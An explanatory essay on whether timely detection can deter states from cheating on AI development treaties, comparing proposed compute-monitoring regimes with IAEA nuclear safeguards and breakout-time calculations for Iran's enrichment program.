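# Timely detection as the goal of AI treaty verification: can the risk of being caught deter cheating?

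## What verification is for, and the agreements under discussion

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Arms control has relied on it for decades. Inspectors count missiles, seismologists look for underground nuclear tests, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn material from civil nuclear programs into bombs. Researchers are now asking whether similar methods could work for artificial intelligence. If the United States and China agreed to limit how far or how fast they develop AI, or only to tell each other about their largest projects, each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

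People disagree about how good the checks would have to be. One standard is prevention, which means making a violation physically or technically impossible, or nearly so. A less demanding standard is timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough that a response can still keep the violator from benefiting. The IAEA's inspections are based on this second standard.

### The basic argument

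A rational state cheats on an agreement only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose a government has promised not to train AI systems above a certain size and is considering doing so secretly. If it succeeds, it gains a lead over its rivals. If they find out before the project is finished, it loses the project and faces whatever punishment follows. The more likely the rivals are to find out in time, the less the attempt is worth, until it is worth less than complying. Verification can therefore deter cheating even when it cannot physically stop a state and might fail to detect a violation.

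This argument is appealing because it doesn't require a system that finds every hidden chip. But it depends on several conditions. Someone has to know how much forbidden activity is enough to matter. The cheating has to take long enough for inspectors to have a decent chance of noticing it before it succeeds. Other states then have to respond with consequences that outweigh what the cheat hoped to gain. A government that sees permanent dominance as the prize, or expects its rivals only to protest, might rationally accept a chance of being caught that would deter a smuggler. The government also acts on its own estimate of that chance, so if it underrates an excellent detection system, the system may catch it but won't have deterred it.

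In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance by someone who is actively hiding it. They want the warning to be "early", meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that detection is very likely. A system can have one of these qualities without the other. Inspectors who are almost certain to find a secret data center, but only in its third year, may be less useful than inspectors with even odds of finding it in its third month.

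### Preventing, deterring and assuring

A verification system might serve to prevent cheating, to deter it, or to assure those who comply that others are complying too. Tax collection illustrates all three. Employers withhold tax from wages before paying them, which prevents cheating by leaving employees little opportunity for it. A self-employed plumber who takes cash could leave half of it off the tax return. The tax office cannot watch every job, so it audits some returns and fines the people it catches, hoping to deter the rest. Assurance gives the plumber's honest competitor, who could go out of business if other plumbers evade tax, grounds to believe that they are paying.

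These aims require different things. Withholding requires control over the money and hardly any detective work. Deterrence requires audits and fines that the plumber knows about and takes seriously, but the office doesn't have to look at most returns, and a well-placed rumor of a crackdown might deter nearly as well as a real one. The rumor does nothing for the honest competitor, who needs evidence of how plumbers actually behave, such as the results of random audits published by an office with a reputation for telling the truth. Random audits take up a lot of time on honest people, which looks like waste to an office that only wants to catch cheats.

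The comparison with states fails when detection comes late. A tax office that finds missing income four years late can still collect it with interest, but a government that has trained a powerful AI model can copy it, and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Producing a model takes a long computation called a training run. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the model exists and has spread.

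Assurance is especially important between rival states, because fear that the other side is cheating is itself a reason to cheat. A government that is happy with a limit might still start a hidden project as insurance if it cannot tell whether its rival has one. An agreement could therefore collapse even if both sides had been keeping to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names assurance as a key aim of its draft treaty. It treats suspicion as normal, arguing that if owners merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

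Instruments alone cannot determine how much assurance is enough. Daley recalls the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have resolved some of the doubt, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks produced no complete ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

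Daley expects the same problem to be worse for AI. Access that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, so the inspected side restricts it. The restriction leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. On this account, better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal a lot about a laboratory's legitimate business.

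### Why the proposals watch computing power

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. An algorithm can be sent by email, but frontier compute, which companies use to train the most capable models of the day, requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips, along with buildings, power and cooling equipment. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" and adds that it can generate evidence before the model is finished. For timely detection, this early evidence is probably the most useful thing about a large training run.

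The supply chain is narrow as well. Alexander (2026) points out in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on one of the proposals below, that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can manufacture them. Inspectors could in principle count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their buyers. Existing chips are harder to account for, but they are concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the same proposal for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put about 99% of the compute that matters for AI in large data centers that their owners could declare.

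Compute is still a proxy for the finished system's capabilities, which are what people worry about. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Daley therefore treats a compute threshold as a workable warning sign for the near term and expects inspectors will have to change what they monitor.

A state could cheat on a compute limit in two ways. It could hide a forbidden training run among the permitted work at a declared site, which is a data center that its owner has reported and opened to monitoring. Or it could set up a covert project, which is AI development that it hides from the other parties, most likely in an undeclared building. At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and have to find out what they are doing. With a covert project, their main task is to find the building, because a large undeclared cluster of chips would usually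 be a violation whatever it was running.

Of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe, inspections and chips that report their own use bear mainly on known facilities, while satellite images, electricity use, customs and bank records, and whistleblowers help find unknown ones. A cheat will use whichever kind of facility inspectors watch less well. Wasil and colleagues regard no single method as foolproof and hope that each will cover gaps in the others.

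None of these verification systems are in place, though much of what they require looks buildable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include designing and installing special-purpose verification hardware. The report deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

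### Three proposals

The strictest agreement under discussion comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon. Under the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic in a computation) and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

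These limits are low enough to rule out training some models that already exist. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the draft. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, and the halt is intended to last for decades if necessary.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive plan called *AI 2040*, or Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

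Alexander describes the deal as one that has to be impossible to cheat on, but most of the essay describes detection. Either country could still train a forbidden model at an audited site, but not without the other noticing. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a follow-up on the same blog, adds a means of prevention, saying that the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them. The plan also accepts that some chips would go untraced. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way. In *Additional research for Plan A*, however, the group reports that many of its own members had different intuitions about covert projects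 and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Daley's article of August 2026 considers a much weaker agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it, but the agreement would not cap the size of runs. Daley presents this warning-only agreement as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a design ready for use.

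Daley argues that such a deal is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks that a small temporary lead will become a monopoly. If a large lead would be decisive, the country ahead would have little reason to give the warning that the country behind would welcome.

A cheat would gain different things under each of the three agreements. Under the MIRI draft, nobody else is advancing, so even a slow hidden project pulls further ahead each month. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep advancing, and a hidden one has to outrun them with a small fraction of the chips, which Rodriguez and Cox say it could not do. Under the warning-only agreement, a state may train whatever it likes as long as it declares it, so the main advantage of secrecy is surprise. The temptation to cheat is probably weakest under this agreement, but so is the protection, since a fully declared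 and lawful run could still produce the system that everyone was afraid of.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no treaty of these kinds exists, and no government has published a draft of one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement was missing.

Some pressure has come from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with the signatures of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

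IFP, a think tank in Washington, observed that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that its request could cover many different policies. IFP still thought some preparation was worthwhile and recommended, among other things, that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

That dialogue is the closest thing to a negotiation. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments planned the next exchange for November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on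 AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The agenda is modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The governments have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Because each government would choose what to report, the channel could not verify compliance with an agreement, and so far the two sides have made no promises about AI development.

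Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent remotely. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

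## How nuclear inspectors define detection in time

Nuclear inspectors have worked to a written standard of timely detection since the early 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires every member except the five recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its civil nuclear material. A committee of nearly 50 states met 82 times in 1970 and 1971 to write a model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153).

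Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either to make a bomb or for "purposes unknown". Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) point out in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that, because of the words "purposes unknown", inspectors don't have to prove that missing material went into a weapon.

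### Why the drafters asked for detection

The treaty itself sets a more ambitious goal, "preventing diversion". But real prevention would have required taking the most dangerous plants out of national control. An American plan proposed this in 1946, as the IAEA (1983) recalls in its booklet *IAEA Safeguards*, but the great powers never agreed on it. By 1970 governments and companies owned the plants. The IAEA had no guards to post there and no power to stop a government from moving its own plutonium.

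Several negotiators explained their thinking in *Safeguards* (1971), a set of short essays by the West German delegate Werner Ungerer and four others. One of them, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, described the task as to "detect and thereby deter". He wanted enough restraint to make governments drop the idea of diversion, and thought that catching them in the act was not the purpose. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission doubted that anyone had ever devised a foolproof way of detecting wrongdoing, let alone of preventing it.

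Some states with large nuclear industries would not ratify the treaty until they had seen the inspection rules, because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn trade secrets. The committee therefore confined routine inspections to agreed points within a plant, capped the working days that inspectors could spend there, and let each state turn down individual inspectors. These concessions made the agreement acceptable but limited how quickly inspectors could notice anything.

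### From words to numbers

The word "timely" is too vague to plan an inspection around. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a panel of technical experts called the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation spent several years turning paragraph 28 into quantities. In 1977 the panel gave the IAEA provisional values for four of them: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. An AI agreement would need some counterpart to each of these four quantities.

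The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a first bomb. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For plutonium, which reactors produce as they run, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

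Detection time depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) estimates conversion time by assuming that the state has already set up the workshop, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimate excludes the time to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the bomb afterwards. On the panel's advice, the IAEA set detection times of the same order of magnitude as conversion times, by which it meant between one and three times as long.

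The table combines the glossary's quantities and conversion times with the timeliness goals that Carlson and colleagues list. A timeliness goal is in effect the longest gap the IAEA's standard rules allow between inspections.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
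| The same materials in unused compounds and mixtures, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Depleted uranium or thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Spent fuel gets a longer interval because it is intensely radioactive and a state would have to separate the plutonium from it chemically (reprocessing) before using it in a weapon. Low-enriched uranium also gets a longer interval because it needs further enrichment.

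The IAEA aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity and a less than 5% chance of raising a false alarm. These figures determine how many items inspectors must test. They don't describe the system as a whole, because the IAEA had no method for calculating how much its cameras and seals raised the chance of detection.

The real rate of false accusations is much lower than 5%, since inspectors look for innocent explanations first. In 1982 they made nearly 1,700 inspections and found many anomalies, usually caused by problems such as misprints, measurement errors and broken instruments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA by default asks the state for clarification, and can then request more information, repeat the measurements or seek wider access. These steps take time, so the care inspectors take to avoid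 false accusations also delays accusations against states that are cheating.

### A worked example: a plutonium store

Suppose a state keeps 200 kg of separated plutonium, as pure oxide, in 100 sealed cans of 2 kg each. Four cans hold one significant quantity. Inspectors visit on March 1, find everything in order, and are due back on March 31.

On March 2 the state removes four cans and puts dummies in their place. If transport takes two days, work begins on March 4. Conversion takes one to three weeks, probably nearer one for a pure compound, so the metal parts are ready between March 11 and March 25. The inspectors return 6 to 20 days too late. If the plutonium had already been metal, the parts would have been ready by March 14 at the latest.

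The inspectors might not notice even then. Testing every can is slow, so they test a random selection. They must test 44 of the 100 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four dummies, and 52 to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that testing a dummy always reveals it.

Surprise visits would make timely detection more likely with the same number of visits per year. With a one-in-thirty chance of a visit on any given day, inspectors would have about a 26% chance of arriving before the parts were finished if conversion took one week, and a 54% chance if it took three. Since they would have a 90% chance of spotting a dummy, the state would face a 24–49% risk of discovery in time.

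A camera that sends its pictures to the IAEA might reveal the theft on March 2, leaving more than a week for a response. If the camera only records, inspectors learn nothing from it until they collect the recording.

### Do the numbers pass their own test?

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the IAEA's inspection goals do not provide timely warning. He accepts the conversion time of 7–10 days for metal. In 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory seems to have finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb within nine days of receiving the metal. But he finds it "puzzling" that the IAEA then allows a month between checks. The permitted factor of three may explain the month, since three times ten days is a month, but it doesn't make the warning any earlier. Cochran adds that actual inspections are less frequent than the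 goals because member states resist them and money is short.

More frequent visits would only partly solve the problem. Cochran argues that even 7–10 days is too short for IAEA staff to write a report and for the agency's board to take it to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. Because warning would come too late, Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run enrichment or reprocessing plants of any size.

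The significant quantity is also in dispute. Cochran's organization has argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. It estimates that a state with little technical skill could build a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 6 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled state could do it with 3 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, also concluded that the thresholds were probably too high, and noted that the US Department of Energy had declared 4 kg of plutonium enough for a weapon.

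The IAEA still uses 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that cutting the figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, which makes the number a political matter for an agency that is chronically short of money. Each inspection would also take more work. In the imaginary store, inspectors would have to test 69 cans instead of 44 because they would be looking for two dummies instead of four.

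At large reprocessing plants, inspectors struggle to meet even the existing standard, because nobody can exactly measure the plutonium flowing through pipes and tanks. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 800 kg. Cochran puts the usual gap between the recorded and measured amounts at 0.5–1%, or 4–8 kg a year, which is up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times the size could lose one significant quantity in little more than a month without the gap looking unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise found that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a plant processing much more than 100 tonnes.

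The IAEA had answered complaints of this kind well before Cochran wrote. Its 1983 booklet describes the detection goals as provisional guidelines, "not rigid requirements", that nobody could deduce from physics alone. Inspectors still have some chance of detecting a smaller theft. A full inventory of a processing plant requires stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than 7–10 days, so a plant that took inventory once per conversion time would never produce anything. The IAEA also thought a sudden large diversion unlikely, because a state would know that the next inventory would expose it and could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice.

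The argument about inventories is persuasive for busy plants but hardly applies to a store of sealed cans. The argument about legal withdrawal is weaker, because a state in a hurry would want to avoid the warning that three months' notice gives.

Much of the disagreement is about what the cheat gains. Finding the theft on March 31 is too late if the gain is a first bomb, but it may still be in time if the gain is an arsenal that a military can rely on, because the IAEA considers one or a few warheads to be well short of an arsenal. Paragraph 28 doesn't settle this. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) reported that after more than a decade of working with the numbers, views still varied widely on what "timely" meant and how much timeliness inspectors needed. They also noted that many member states were coming to care more about assurance that nobody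 was cheating than about deterring cheats.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these calculations start from material that a state has declared. The IAEA assumed that a cheating state might have secret workshops, but it expected the plutonium or uranium to come from a known site, where the accounts would show that it was missing. Its officials recognized that a state could instead build an entirely separate secret program. According to Carlson and colleagues, the officials thought that inspectors could not observe such a program with the methods of the day, and that no government would let an international police force roam its territory looking for one. They expected national intelligence services to raise the alarm.

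Iraq was a treaty member with a full safeguards agreement when Israel bombed a declared Iraqi nuclear research center in 1981. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that people then asked whether inspectors would have caught any misuse of the reactor there in time for anyone to act. The IAEA replied in a 1983 booklet that Iraq was abiding by its obligations and that the planned inspections would have been more than adequate.

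After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping access to Iraq. Inspectors found undeclared nuclear material, work on enriching uranium, reprocessing experiments and a bomb design. Some of this activity had taken place close to the sites they had been visiting. Routine inspections had missed it because they checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had no procedure for checking whether they were complete. The IAEA had the right to demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no specific location to request.

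More frequent visits to the declared sites would have made little difference. If forbidden material never enters the accounts, inspectors will find no discrepancy in them even if they visit every day. The IAEA made matters worse by concentrating its inspections where there was most material, so much of the work went to Japan, Germany and Canada. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that looking for undeclared facilities was probably more important than further improving checks at declared ones, but warned that diversion from declared sites would become more attractive if those checks deteriorated.

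### How the idea of timeliness changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which gained urgency that year when North Korea refused a special inspection. Under existing legal powers, inspectors began to take environmental samples at declared sites, because particles on a surface can reveal unreported work, and they made more unannounced visits. Other measures required states' consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including nuclear-related manufacturing and trade, and must let inspectors into nuclear-related places beyond its declared facilities.

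The protocol is voluntary. By May 2020 it was in force in 136 states, but five states with nuclear facilities and full safeguards agreements had not even negotiated one. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot reach its "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use.

The broader conclusion, which covers the whole country, lets inspectors visit known sites less often. The short conversion times assume that a secret workshop is ready. If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that a country has no such workshop, the country would have to build one before it could convert the material, which gives inspectors longer to notice. For these countries the IAEA at first lengthened the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to twelve, and for fresh fuel containing plutonium from one month to three. If the IAEA has missed a hidden workshop,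 however, the longer intervals could give the country time to convert material before inspectors notice.

The IAEA later dropped these standard figures too. Under its state-level concept, analysts work out the plausible routes by which a particular country could obtain bomb material, then decide how often to check each step. For example, a country might remove declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and make metal parts at an unknown location.

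The definition of detection time has changed accordingly. An older edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step along such a route. A cheater who must take three steps, each with an independent 40% chance of discovery, has a 78% chance of being caught at some point, though discovery at the last step may come too late to help.

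The significant quantity loses most of its importance when work is undeclared. A few grams of plutonium in a secret laboratory are not enough for a bomb, but they violate the agreement and may be the earliest evidence of a program that could eventually make one. Carlson and colleagues therefore consider the measure inapplicable to the search for undeclared activities. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, proposed extending the timeliness objective to those activities.

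This approach is more sensible than a uniform timetable, but it leaves more to judgment. From 2012, several states objected that it could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. In 2014 the member states resolved that the IAEA must stay within existing agreements and consult each state concerned. The IAEA keeps its plan for each country internal, which makes it harder for a cheating state to know how much time it has, but also prevents other governments from checking that inspectors would arrive in time.

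## Breakout time and the Iran agreement

The IAEA's conversion times start from nuclear material that a state already holds. In the early 2010s, Iran had no weapons-grade uranium, but it had thousands of machines that could make it. Other governments wanted to know how long Iran would take to produce enough for one nuclear weapon, which they called its breakout time.

In 2015, as negotiators neared a deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, explained how to calculate breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Weapons-grade uranium is at least 90% uranium-235, and one significant quantity of it weighs about 27 kg. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich it, a plant converts the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and spins it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the two because uranium-238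 is slightly heavier. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU).

### The calculation

Breakout time is the separative work that one weapon requires, divided by the work that all the centrifuges together can do in a year.

Enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, each of which could do up to 1 SWU a year. At that rate, one weapon's worth would have taken 0.56 years (5,000 divided by 9,000), or between six and seven months. Another 9,000 IR-1s stood idle, and switching them on would have halved the time. Using the newer IR-2m would have shortened it too, since each was rated at 5 SWU a year and 1,000 of them could do the work of 5,000 IR-1s.

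The remaining input is the uranium fed into the centrifuges. Iran had 7.5 to 8 tons of uranium hexafluoride already enriched to 3.5%. Heinonen estimated that using it would cut breakout time with 9,000 centrifuges to three months.

Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238, and most of that happens at the start, so 3.5% is closer to 90% than it may seem. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are uranium-235, and suppose the plant keeps all seven. To reach 5%, it has to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 60% another 23. Reaching 90% then means removing only about four more.

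Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs, has published figures for the work needed to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, measured in separative work units (SWU). It takes about 19,460 SWU starting from natural uranium, 5,990 from uranium enriched to 5%, and 560 from uranium enriched to 60%. A state with enough 60% uranium for five weapons has therefore done about 97% of the enrichment work.

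Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon. The table scales Iran Watch's figures to 27 kg for one weapon and applies them to two plants. One has 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, the number the 2015 agreement let Iran use. The other is Iran Watch's hypothetical secret site, where 3,132 advanced centrifuges together provide about 14,340 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Work for one weapon | Time with 5,060 IR-1s | Time with 3,132 advanced centrifuges |
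|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,260 SWU | 12 months | 4 months |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 1,620 SWU | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 150 SWU | 11 days | 4 days |

These are minimum times. They leave out the time to build a plant or rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment, and they assume that no machines break.

### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

Iran made the agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was about two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The new agreement lengthened it to about 12 months.

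It did so by limiting each input to the calculation. Iran had owned 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). For ten years, it could use no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium. For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level.

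The limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium depended on each other. As the table shows, 5,060 old centrifuges would be enough for a quick breakout if Iran had a stock of 60% uranium. Starting from 5% uranium, they could produce enough material for a bomb in four months, but this would require nearly 600 kg of uranium, and the 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride Iran was allowed to keep contains only about 200 kg. Iran would have had to make most of the bomb material from natural uranium, which takes about a year. Iran also agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor and to forgo reprocessing for 15 years, which closed off the plutonium route.

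Heinonen treats breakout time as the time to detect a violation plus the time to bring the state back into compliance. If Iran enriched openly at a known plant, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board might need another week or two to refer the case to the Security Council. A breakout time of one year would then leave most of the year for diplomacy, sanctions or a military strike.

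If Iran tried to hide its activities, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. Heinonen expected the first results to take at least two months, and a second set of samples and Iran's explanations to take at least another month. Arguments over what counted as a breach could take many more months. For the deal described in the press, with 6,500 centrifuges and a larger stockpile, he calculated a breakout time of only seven to eight months. He thought other governments might have just three or four months to act.

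The 12 months are a margin for delays that nobody can predict, and no calculation shows that 12 is the right number. Critics of the deal complained that the margin was "only" a year and lasted only a decade. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* follows the logic of timely detection, describing the realistic goal as making breakout "a more difficult and unattractive policy option". The deal's supporters did not expect it to make a bomb impossible.

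### The secret route

A one-year breakout time at declared plants is a poor guide to the risk from undeclared ones. US intelligence agencies had long thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities, a route that analysts call "sneak-out". Iran had tried something similar before with its Fordow enrichment plant, which it built secretly inside a mountain. The world learned of the plant only in 2009.

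Such plants can be small. Iran Watch estimates that 3,132 centrifuges would fit in a space the size of two ice hockey rinks, and about 1,000 on two and a half basketball courts. Iran could also split its centrifuges between two sites, so that one would survive if someone found and bombed the other.

A small plant is easier to hide but has to run for longer, which gives informants and careless employees more chances to expose it. A secret site of 1,044 advanced centrifuges would need more than four years to make enough material for five weapons from natural uranium, but 45 days from uranium already enriched to 60%. Limiting the declared stockpile therefore slows the secret route as well, unless the state has an undeclared supply of enriched uranium.

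Heinonen was particularly worried that Iran would combine the two routes by enriching uranium partway at a known plant and then moving it to a small hidden one. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for every centrifuge as well as the uranium. The agreement therefore let them monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts and gave them a right to timely inspections at undeclared sites. Heinonen still expected surprises. The Soviet Union had run centrifuges for years without detection despite intense Western spying, and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant had come as a shock.

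### From uranium to a weapon

After enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, fit it into an explosive device, and probably make the device small enough for a missile. In 2020, former US officials estimated that this would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from the same year estimated that Iran would need six months to make the uranium but two years to make the weapon.

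The Arms Control Association argues that people who confuse the two periods exaggerate the danger and may talk themselves into a military strike. It also doubts that any government would risk so much for a single untested device. If Iran wanted several weapons, it would need more uranium and more time, and would be easier to catch.

That last argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Once a state has a large stock of 60% uranium, producing the material for additional bombs takes little extra time. In June 2025 the head of US Central Command, General Michael Kurilla, testified that Iran could make enough material for one simple weapon in a week and enough for ten in three weeks, CBS News reported.

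The weapon work gives other governments longer to respond, but it leaves less for inspectors to find. Engineers can make the non-nuclear parts in a laboratory before or during enrichment. The enrichment plant is large and its product is measurable, so breakout time covers the stage that inspectors can follow best. After the uranium leaves the plant, other governments might have months to act but not know where to look.

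### What happened after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying for about a year. In January 2019, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 months.

From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in steps, which it announced to the IAEA in advance and inspectors confirmed. By June 2020 it had more than 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. Iranian officials said they would return to the limits if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association found this believable because the breaches were open and reversible.

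Inspectors began to lose access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared plants, it would have more than 1,300 spare advanced ones, enough for one of the small secret sites described above.

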